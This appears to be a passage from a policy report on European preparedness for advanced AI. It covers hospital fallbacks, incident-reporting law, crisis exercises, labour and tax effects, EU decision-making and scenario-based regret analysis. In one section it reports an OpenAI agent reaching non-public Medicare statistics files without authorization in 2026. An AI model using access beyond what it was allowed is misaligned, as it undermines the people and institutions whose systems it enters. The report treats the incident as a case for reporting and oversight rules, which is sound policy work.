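| AI assistant for medical records | Disconnect from its foreign supplier | Open-weight model on reserved chips |
| Prescriptions | Keep readable, block changes | Paper for new prescriptions |
| Intensive care monitors | Keep running on their own network | None |

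In *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, New Zealand's cyber security agency, the NCSC, recommends replacing or isolating old systems where possible, because they are often hard to repair quickly.

The government may be unable to switch off the agent. If it runs in a domestic data centre, officials can order the operator to stop it, provided the law gives them this power. If it runs in another country, they have to ask the developer or the foreign government to shut it down, and block its access to the hospitals in the meantime.

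The substitute for the records assistant needs computing capacity immediately. If the hospital staff use AI as much as the officials in the earlier estimate, they need about 1,140 chips, just over 1 per cent of a gigafactory's chips. The operator's contract should specify whose work stops to free the chips and who can give that order at night.

Recovery, which is easy to neglect, means restoring records from a copy made before the attack, checking them against paper notes, and reconnecting systems in an agreed order. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports that auditors found Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, was not well placed to keep working or recover after a major cyber incident. Two years later, the agency received a warning about an AI agent.

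### The Australian case

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using emails and texts that the government released to parliament.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident after reviewing past training and evaluation runs |
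| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address at Services Australia meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the problem |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute find out |

News of the breach took roughly 13 weeks to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took about eight weeks to record the breach and about four more to tell anyone in Australia, and the news then took nine days to move through the government. A strict reporting deadline could have saved most of the four weeks, and a staffed emergency address could have saved most of the nine days. Only better monitoring, by OpenAI or Services Australia, could have shortened the first eight weeks.

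The direct harm was small. The portal held aggregated statistics rather than patient records, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. The government set up a task force, began a forensic investigation and ordered a rapid review. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its slow response.

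On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a safety regulator. The regulator would be able to penalise companies that failed to report incidents quickly or to allow independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Legislation is due in 2027. The recommendations do not yet create a reporting duty or set a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

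Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes two recommendations that are in tension. One would give legal protection to developers who disclose incidents and near misses, while the other would create a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. A company that fears prosecution may consult its lawyers before reporting an incident to the government. The law could reduce this problem by protecting what a company reports promptly and punishing concealment more heavily than the original failure.

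### Would Europe have heard sooner?

The most relevant EU duty is in the AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. On 2 August, the AI Office gained the power to penalise these developers. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August.

But OpenAI could have argued that the duty did not apply. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and the Act's definition excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The AI Office might have replied that the agent was a version of a model already on sale. The Office would also have had to show that copying non-public statistics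 was a "serious" incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives a two-day deadline for reporting serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but the Australian breach caused no such disruption.

The European Commission has published a template for reporting serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Act legal explains that a developer can send a first report with gaps if it says what is missing, so missing facts would not have justified delaying the report.

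The Act's separate reporting rule for high-risk systems, Article 73, has firmer deadlines. Companies have 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, or ten if someone may have died, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. An agent researching medical spending would probably not count as a high-risk system. Mengesha and colleagues write that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in July, so planners should check which parts now apply.

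Other laws would have added little. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires the operator of an attacked service to report the breach, which it can do only if it notices. Data protection law covers personal data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed any. Schwab and colleagues found no incident reporting rules for general-purpose AI in France or Germany beyond the EU's.

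If the portal had been in Belgium, therefore, it is unclear whether any duty would have led to a warning before September. A government could partly fill this gap without a new law by using its purchasing contracts to require every AI supplier to report unauthorised access to public systems, including access by unreleased models, within three days of discovering it. This would cover most large developers, but not those without government customers.

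### What exercises can show

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of "Day After" games, which simulate disruption caused by advanced AI. The players include policymakers, company leaders, academics and international partners. The number of games indicates how many people have had a chance to practise, but it doesn't measure whether they would now respond better.

Games are useful for exposing confusion over authority. Two ministries may discover that each thought it was in charge, or that neither can order a data centre to stop running a model. Officials can also compare their country's capabilities with those that players asked for in RAND's Infinite Potential games. But designers choose the problems that players face, so a frightening game is not evidence that the crisis is likely. Games also can't show that hospital backups work, because players only discuss them.

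Governments can also test their real systems. Britain's 2026 assessment covered all 23 of its national response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team challenged the findings, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Governments could also run a smaller test by sending a realistic warning to a ministry's public security address at 2.42 a.m., when OpenAI's email arrived, and measuring how long it takes to reach the minister. Australia took nine days, and any government should be able to do better.

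### Triggers and who measures them

A trigger is a measurable event that starts a response agreed in advance. For example, when a model can attack a simulated power grid without human help, grid operators might have to disable remote access to old equipment within a week. With triggers, people who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree on how to respond to a given event.

Frontier developers already use such triggers in their own safety policies. Mengesha and colleagues note that the thresholds vary widely between companies and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. A developer under commercial pressure also has a reason to measure late or interpret the result in its own favor. A state emergency plan that depends on that result may never take effect, even if everyone follows the written rules.

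A usable trigger specifies who must take the measurement and by when, who receives the result, and how soon that person must act. It should also specify what happens if the result is missing. For example, if the national institute can't test a new model within 30 days of its release, the plan could treat the threshold as crossed. This rule would cause some false alarms, so it suits measures that do little harm if they prove unnecessary, such as extra monitoring, better than shutting down a service.

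Economic triggers seem simpler because statistics offices already measure unemployment. But figures for the most exposed workers come from small samples. Suppose a survey reaches 2,000 accountants and clerks each quarter, of whom 6 per cent are unemployed. The standard error of the change between two independent quarterly samples is

√(2 × 0.06 × 0.94 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0075,

or 0.75 percentage points. A trigger set at a rise of one point would go off by chance in about one quarter in eleven. With 20,000 people in the survey, false alarms would be very rare. A government could pay for a larger survey or use payroll records, which cover almost everyone in regular employment.

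### The evidence on jobs

The 2026 evidence shows weaker employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, but not mass unemployment caused by AI. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs is 19 per cent below that of their peers. AI may not explain the whole gap, since employers also hire fewer beginners when they are unsure about the economy.

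One reason experienced workers have been less affected may be that writing code is only one part of producing software that people want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, without a corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). For office work, Negele and colleagues cite some earlier surveys that hint at higher productivity and others that report a negligible effect.

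These findings can all be true. AI may be doing tasks that firms used to give to beginners, while experienced staff still decide what to build and check the results. In that case, total unemployment is a poor trigger, because a firm can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off. Monthly figures on new hires by age and occupation would show the change sooner.

### Support for displaced workers

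Some labour measures are worth having whatever happens to AI, while others make sense only if AI takes over most office work.

| Measure | If AI progress stalls | If AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly hiring figures by age and occupation | Improve ordinary job policy | Give early warning |
| Retraining for existing vacancies | Helps with staff shortages | Loses value if AI also takes the new jobs |
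| State top-up for workers on reduced hours | Saves jobs in a recession | Delays job losses but doesn't prevent them |
| Temporary income support, in law but not yet active | Costs little and stays unused | Could start within weeks |
| Permanent payments from AI profits | Little reason to introduce them | Might replace lost wages |

Retraining is the most popular of these, but it deserves some caution. A bookkeeper who spends two years learning to audit software may find that AI can do that work by the time she finishes. Short courses tied to a specific employer's vacancy carry less risk. Care work and building trades may be safer for longer because AI has progressed more slowly on physical tasks, but not every displaced office worker can or wants to do those jobs.

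Temporary income support is the policy best suited to an automatic trigger. Parliament could decide now how much displaced workers would receive and for how long, and let payments begin when payroll records show that employment has fallen by a set amount. Ministers would still need a way to stop the payments after a false alarm.

### Public revenue if wages shrink

A worker who loses a job to AI stops paying income tax and social contributions. The government recovers part of the money if the employer's profit rises, but much less if the employer pays the savings to a foreign AI supplier. If total wages fall by *W*, the tax rate is *t* on wages and *c* on profits, and a share *f* of the savings goes abroad, the lost revenue is

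*W* × (*t* − (1 − *f*) × *c*).

A hypothetical country taxes wages at 40 per cent and profits at 20 per cent. If annual wages fall by €12.5bn and half of employers' savings go abroad, the country loses €3.75bn a year in tax revenue. It would need almost €19bn of extra taxable profit to recover that amount. If all the savings stay in the country as taxable profit, it loses €2.5bn a year. At an average wage of €40,000, the fall in wages equals about 312,000 jobs, and paying each of those workers €15,000 in benefits would cost another €4.7bn. The calculation leaves out new jobs and economic growth.

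One of the Centre for Future Generations' twenty measures is to protect national tax bases from job losses, which it classes as long-term because the reform would take many years. Each alternative to taxing wages has a drawback. Companies can move profits abroad, and a tax on computing power would discourage the data centres that the EU wants to attract. Sales taxes are harder to avoid because a government can collect them where the customer lives, but they take the largest share of income from people who earn little, including those who have just lost their jobs.

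A finance ministry can wait until AGI looks closer before choosing among these taxes. Meanwhile, it can publish a yearly estimate of how a 5, 10 or 20 per cent fall in wages would affect revenue and benefit spending, and prepare draft tax changes for each case. A modest shift away from taxing wages could begin earlier, since ageing populations already leave many European countries with fewer workers to tax.

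## Writing the plan and judging it

Different ministries are responsible for a tax reform, a chip contract and a hospital's backup model, and the EU makes some of the decisions. Someone has to work out how these measures fit together and who makes each decision. Negele and colleagues would start with a report modelled on the September 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank.

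### The proposed process

The Commission President would appoint a lead author with strong technical credibility and the highest political standing. The author would report directly to her but would be free to reach conclusions that she or the AI industry disliked. A small team would do the research, commission work from outside experts and finish within about six months. The author would then present the report at a dedicated event to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet. Diplomats could use the event to gather support from governments.

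Much of this comes from Draghi's example. He had a mandate from the Commission President, a team of 11 Commission staff and advice from prominent academics. He kept to one subject, named who should be responsible for his proposals and set timetables for them. His standing made his findings harder to dismiss. Negele and colleagues want the new report to be equally frank about trade-offs, since Europe can't avoid large investments and have full sovereignty, complete privacy, the most innovation and the least risk all at once.

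Unlike Draghi's report, the AGI report would need AI specialists on its team, including some who currently work for frontier developers, and hiring them might cost several times normal EU salaries. The report would also have to go further than Draghi's into matters that national governments control, such as military AI and intelligence.

Both differences make it harder to finish in six months. Security clearances for recruits from industry can take six to 18 months, according to the Centre for Future Generations, so the team would have to borrow people national governments have already cleared, or leave secret material to a separate annex. Employees of frontier developers could also steer the report towards measures that benefit their companies, so they should explain the technology and check the facts but not draft recommendations on what governments buy.

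### Would a report delay action?

One objection is that Europe already has enough reports. The European Policy Innovation Council, a think tank, found that a year after Draghi's report the EU had fully implemented only 43 of his 383 recommendations, or 11.2 per cent. By July 2026 the share had risen to 15.7 per cent, about 60 recommendations, according to Realtid's *Två år efter Draghirapporten*. Nearly all of the increase came before the end of January.

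Other organisations get higher figures because they count differently. The French think tank Institut Montaigne split the report into 567 detailed recommendations, gave credit for partial progress and weighted the results by complexity. The Joint European Disruptive Initiative (JEDI) tracks only the 30 measures it considers most important. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Rapport Draghi* puts JEDI's latest figure at 26 per cent, although none of the 30 measures is complete.

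| Count | A year after the report | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, fully implemented | 11.2% | 15.7% (July 2026) |
| EPIC, fully or partly implemented | 31.3% | 41.3% (July 2026) |
| JEDI, progress on 30 measures | 14% | 26% (September 2026) |
| Institut Montaigne, weighted progress | No figure | 30% (May 2026) |

The 31.3 per cent combines the 43 complete recommendations with 77 that Encompass, a European affairs magazine, lists as partly implemented. These counts show that agreement on a diagnosis produces few finished reforms, though they don't show what the EU would have done without Draghi. Encompass warns that his report could become "a Brussels vocabulary rather than a reform program", and the same could easily happen to an AGI report.

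A drafter can learn more from the pattern of progress than from the totals. Institut Montaigne attributes two-thirds of the progress to steps that the Commission could take alone. The EU had fully implemented only 3 per cent of the more ambitious reforms, which need both the European Parliament and the member states. Money explains less of the delay than one might expect. *The Draghi report, two years on*, Díez Catalán's analysis for Spain's central bank, found that 53 per cent of the proposals it studied need no new public investment.

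He concludes that reforms advance when governments share a sense of urgency. In December 2024, analysts rated defence the hardest area to reform. But the share of defence measures at least partly in place rose from 22 to 53 per cent between September 2025 and July 2026, as doubts grew about American protection. Energy and digital policy, which matter most for computing capacity, moved slowly. Planners can have legal texts and budgets ready for when a crisis changes governments' minds.

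Negele and colleagues give three reasons for writing a report before taking major action:

1. Mistakes would be expensive, and there might be little time to correct them.
2. AGI would affect economic, social, foreign and security policy at once, so the measures have to fit together.
3. Technical details can change which policy makes sense. For example, developers have shifted computing power from training towards inference, which affects what kind of data centre Europe needs.

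The first reason is convincing for a €680bn expansion of data centres but does not apply to a staffed emergency address. The second justifies analysing the measures together, but judging by the Draghi figures, officials should be able to adopt them separately. The third is also an argument against taking a long time to write a report. The Centre for Future Generations describes a 500-page Dutch government study of AI that took three and a half years to write and never mentioned large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

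The experts the European Commission consulted in April 2026 thought the next one to two years could be decisive. If von der Leyen ordered a report in March 2027 and received it in September, only seven months of the two years would remain. The AI Omnibus took eight months to go from proposal to law, so even a law proposed the day the report came out would probably be too late.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to make every measure wait for the report. Ministries can add withdrawal clauses to AI contracts, store open-weight models and run crisis exercises now. The report should focus on decisions that are hard to reverse, such as large data centre programmes, frontier models, tax reform and using ASML as a bargaining asset.

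### Who may decide what

A recommendation is of little use if the institution it addresses lacks the power to carry it out. The Commission proposes EU laws, but the European Parliament and the national governments, which meet in the Council, have to pass them. Most AI law needs a qualified majority in the Council, which means at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

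| Decision | Who has to agree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Most AI law | Qualified majority of governments, and the European Parliament | A duty to report incidents involving unreleased models |
| The EU's long-term budget | Every government, with Parliament's consent | Funding for gigafactories from 2028 |
| EU rules on tax | Every government | A common tax on AI profits |
| EU foreign policy | Normally every government | A joint position on access to American models |
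| National tax and welfare | The national government and parliament | Temporary income support |
| Defence and intelligence | The national government | A model for military planning |

A single veto can therefore delay the money for a law that most governments support. Negele and colleagues give the example of Hungary, which vetoed an €18bn aid package for Ukraine and forced the other governments to improvise another way to pay for it. The drafters of a preparedness plan should find a second way to fund its measures beforehand. If one government blocked a common fund for reserve chips, for instance, the others could sign a joint purchase contract.

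Majority voting doesn't guarantee action either. The EU has an Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that lets it retaliate against economic pressure from other countries, but governments with different trade interests may be unwilling to use it. For example, a German carmaker and an Irish data centre operator would lose different amounts in a dispute with the United States.

### An EU plan, national plans or a smaller group

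The best argument for a single EU plan is that the member states share a market and many of the same suppliers. The EU would have more influence than any one country in negotiations over chips. With 27 separate plans, governments could also all be relying on the same spare computing capacity, and nobody would notice until the emergency. For example, if five governments each expected to use 5,000 chips at one gigafactory during a cut-off, they would need 25,000 chips between them.

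National governments still have good reasons to start first. They control hospitals, police and welfare payments, and Germany would need crisis procedures even if the other 26 EU states wrote none. Bitkom's *Make AGI preparedness a national priority* (2026) urges the German government to try to coordinate with its EU partners but not to wait for them where it can act alone. It suggests that the government's AI Task Force, or a similar body, take responsibility for strategic questions about AGI.

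Bitkom represents more than 2,000 digital companies, and its proposals reflect that. They include easier rules for data centres, more venture capital, looser data rules and more public spending on AI. None of its six headline recommendations concerns emergency procedures or income support. Bitkom calculates that Germany plans to spend just over €1bn of a €555bn federal budget on civilian AI, which is less than 0.2 per cent. We cannot tell from that share how much of any extra money should go to preparedness.

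A smaller group of willing states could move faster than the EU and include countries outside it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* (2025) proposes forming this group through the European Political Community, a forum for European leaders, with countries such as the UK, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Britain would contribute the UK AI Security Institute, and Norway already hosts a significant share of Europe's AI computing. The Tony Blair Institute wants this wider Europe to secure at least 10 per cent of the world's computing capacity, below the Snabe blueprint's target of 15 per cent.

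The European Future AI Initiative shows that a few EU states can launch a project without the others. But a small group can also weaken the states left out. The ten members that had favoured status under the American diffusion framework could have formed a coalition, and they had little reason to bargain for Poland or Portugal. The EU treaties also allow nine or more members to adopt common rules among themselves through "enhanced cooperation", which keeps the EU institutions involved and lets other members join later.

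The three approaches suit different tasks. The EU should handle legislation, the joint negotiation over chips and an inventory of shared capacity. National governments should write the emergency and welfare measures. A smaller group of countries can test models or run a shared laboratory. The national plans should follow one template so that the Commission can compare them and spot chips or specialists that several governments are counting on.

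### Speed and democratic control

Quick decisions can exclude the people who bear the costs. In a European bargain over ASML, for example, a Dutch veto would slow the deal, but it would also force the other governments to compensate the Netherlands for any Chinese retaliation. A plan that simply removed vetoes would also remove this protection.

Parliaments can debate emergency powers in advance, which might take a year, so that a minister can use them within an hour. For example, a law could let a minister take over up to 10 per cent of the chips at publicly supported data centres during an emergency, for 14 days unless parliament extended the power. The minister would have to tell parliament within a day. Operators could challenge the decision in court afterwards, and the law would set their compensation.

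The AGI report's lead author should have no such powers, because nobody will have elected that person. The report's assumptions and calculations should be public except where secrecy is essential, and a parliamentary committee with security clearance should see the rest. This would take time, but governments are unlikely to get hundreds of billions of euros approved based on calculations that no parliament has checked.

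### Testing options against five futures

Choosing what goes into the plan is difficult because a measure that is essential in one future can be wasteful in another. The Centre for Future Generations tested its options against five scenarios:

- **Plateau.** AI improves steadily but with diminishing returns. Europe narrows the gap, and open-weight models spread.
- **Big AI.** Progress continues at its current pace, and a few companies control the strongest systems.
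- **Arms Race.** The United States and China compete over AI, tighten export controls and neglect safety.
- **Diplomacy.** A serious incident, or strong evidence of danger, leads governments to negotiate safety standards and perhaps a pause.
- **Takeoff.** AI systems automate their own research and improve very quickly.

Each evaluator scored more than forty options, stated how confidently they would recommend each one, and chose a top ten. The centre kept the twenty that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those with both high confidence and many top-ten votes. It marked an option as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw a significant danger in it in particular scenarios.

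In the published assessments, an option's value depends on the scenario. The centre calls special zones for data centres critical in Arms Race and Takeoff but only "valuable" in Plateau. Protecting tax revenue from job losses is critical in Takeoff and much less urgent in Plateau. Government expertise comes closest to being equally useful in every scenario, since officials have to assess dangerous systems in some and manage ordinary AI use in others.

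This is a sensible way to screen a long list, but it has weaknesses. Words such as "critical", "important" and "valuable" make it hard to see when an option isn't worth its cost. Progress slows on its own in only one of the five scenarios, Plateau, so an option that fails if AI falls short of expectations can still do well in the other four. A government that thinks a slowdown is likely should give Plateau more weight.

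The centre also warns against picking only some measures from its list, because it thinks they work as a system and that partial implementation could leave Europe with fragmented capabilities. Some measures do depend on others. But if the EU implements an AGI plan at the pace of the Draghi report, less than a fifth of it will be complete after two years. Drafters should therefore choose measures that are useful on their own and state which ones depend on others.

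### A worked example of regret

A regret table helps when officials can describe several futures but don't trust anyone's probabilities for them. Suppose a government can afford only one of three measures. The scores in this table are invented. Higher scores are better, and a negative score means the measure costs more than it is worth.

| Measure | Plateau | Big AI | Arms Race | Diplomacy | Takeoff |
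|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert staff and crisis exercises | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Reserved chips running open-weight models | −1 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Large data centre programme | −5 | 8 | 10 | −2 | 9 |

Regret is the difference between a measure's score and the best score in the same future. In Plateau, the best score is 2, so the data centres, at −5, have a regret of 7. In Arms Race, the best score is 10, so the staff and exercises, at 3, also have a regret of 7. The last column below shows the largest regret in each row.

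| Measure | Worst score | Average score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert staff and crisis exercises | **2** | 3.0 | 7 |
| Reserved chips running open-weight models | −1 | 3.8 | **3** |
| Large data centre programme | −5 | **4.0** | 7 |

Each rule selects a different measure. A government that wants the best possible worst case chooses the staff and exercises. If it wants to avoid a badly wrong choice, it chooses the reserved chips, which have the smallest maximum regret. The data centres have the best average result, but that average is based on all five futures being equally likely.

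Changing this assumption can reverse the result. Let *p* be the probability of Plateau, and let the other four futures share the remaining probability equally. The average scores are then

- staff and exercises: 3.25 − 1.25*p*
- reserved chips: 5 − 6*p*
- data centres: 6.25 − 11.25*p*.

The data centres are the best option only if *p* is below about 24 per cent. The reserved chips are best between 24 and 37 per cent, and the staff and exercises are best above 37 per cent. Ministers who disagree about the data centres can now see that they disagree partly about how likely AI progress is to stall.

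The regret rule has a flaw too, because its choice can depend on options nobody wants. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth measure that scores 20 in Arms Race and −10 everywhere else. The largest regret for the reserved chips rises to 12, while the largest for the data centres rises only to 10. The rule now selects the data centres, although none of the original scores has changed. Officials should remove unrealistic options before they calculate regret.

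No rule can determine how cautious a government should be, and a technical team shouldn't settle that question by choosing a formula. If a measure ranks first under every rule, officials can recommend it with confidence. If the ranking depends on the rule, they should show ministers the table and let them decide. Officials can also look for a cheaper version of the measure, such as buying sites first and data centres later, which did better in the earlier break-even test.

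### A checklist for the finished plan

The four questions for auditing existing strategies apply to whole documents. A finished plan needs a stricter check, measure by measure.

| Item | What to ask | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Which official is responsible, and does that person have the legal power to act? | "Member states and stakeholders" |
| Money | How much is there, from which budget, and is it new? | A sum that the government hopes to "mobilise" |
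| Date | When will an outsider be able to see the result? | "In the medium term" |
| Trigger | Does the measure start now or after an event, and who checks whether the event has happened? | "If AGI emerges" |
| Review | Who checks the measure, how often, and what result would end it? | A review by the measure's own sponsor |
| Compute access | Which chips, sites and models does it need, and has anyone tested whether they would be available? | "Sufficient computing capacity" |

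"Strengthen the resilience of hospitals" fails on every item. A version that passes might make the health ministry's chief technology officer responsible for installing a substitute for the foreign records assistant in all public hospitals by 1 October 2027. The ministry would set aside €30m from its 2027 budget. Hospitals would switch to the substitute if the supplier's service stopped for two hours, and the national audit office would test ten hospitals every six months. The contract for the chips would state whose work stops to make room for the substitute.

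Six months is a reasonable interval for reviewing measures that depend on what AI can do. At a four-month doubling time, the length of the tasks that AI can complete almost triples between reviews. The plan should also define "implemented" before the work starts, because the Draghi trackers show that a government could otherwise choose the most flattering count.

Assumptions about compute access need their own tests, because several of them depend on foreign decisions.

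| Assumption | Test | Prepare in case it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New chips will arrive on time | Ask the supplier for delivery dates, assembly sites and the licences it needs | A list of services that get the existing chips first |
| The foreign model will stay available | Switch it off for a day | An installed substitute and trained staff |
| The government can claim chips in an emergency | Call the operator at night and time the handover | Capacity that the government pays to keep free |
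| A new site will have electricity | Get a connection date in writing from the grid operator | Space at a site that is already running |
| The estimate of demand is right | Compare it with measured use every year | An option to buy or release capacity |

Testing these assumptions one at a time can miss the most serious failure. A single order from the American government could stop chip deliveries, software updates and access to models on the same day. If the backup for a withdrawn model depends on buying more NVIDIA chips, the service and its backup depend on the same government. At least one exercise a year should therefore remove all American supplies at once and measure which essential services still work after a day, a month and a year.
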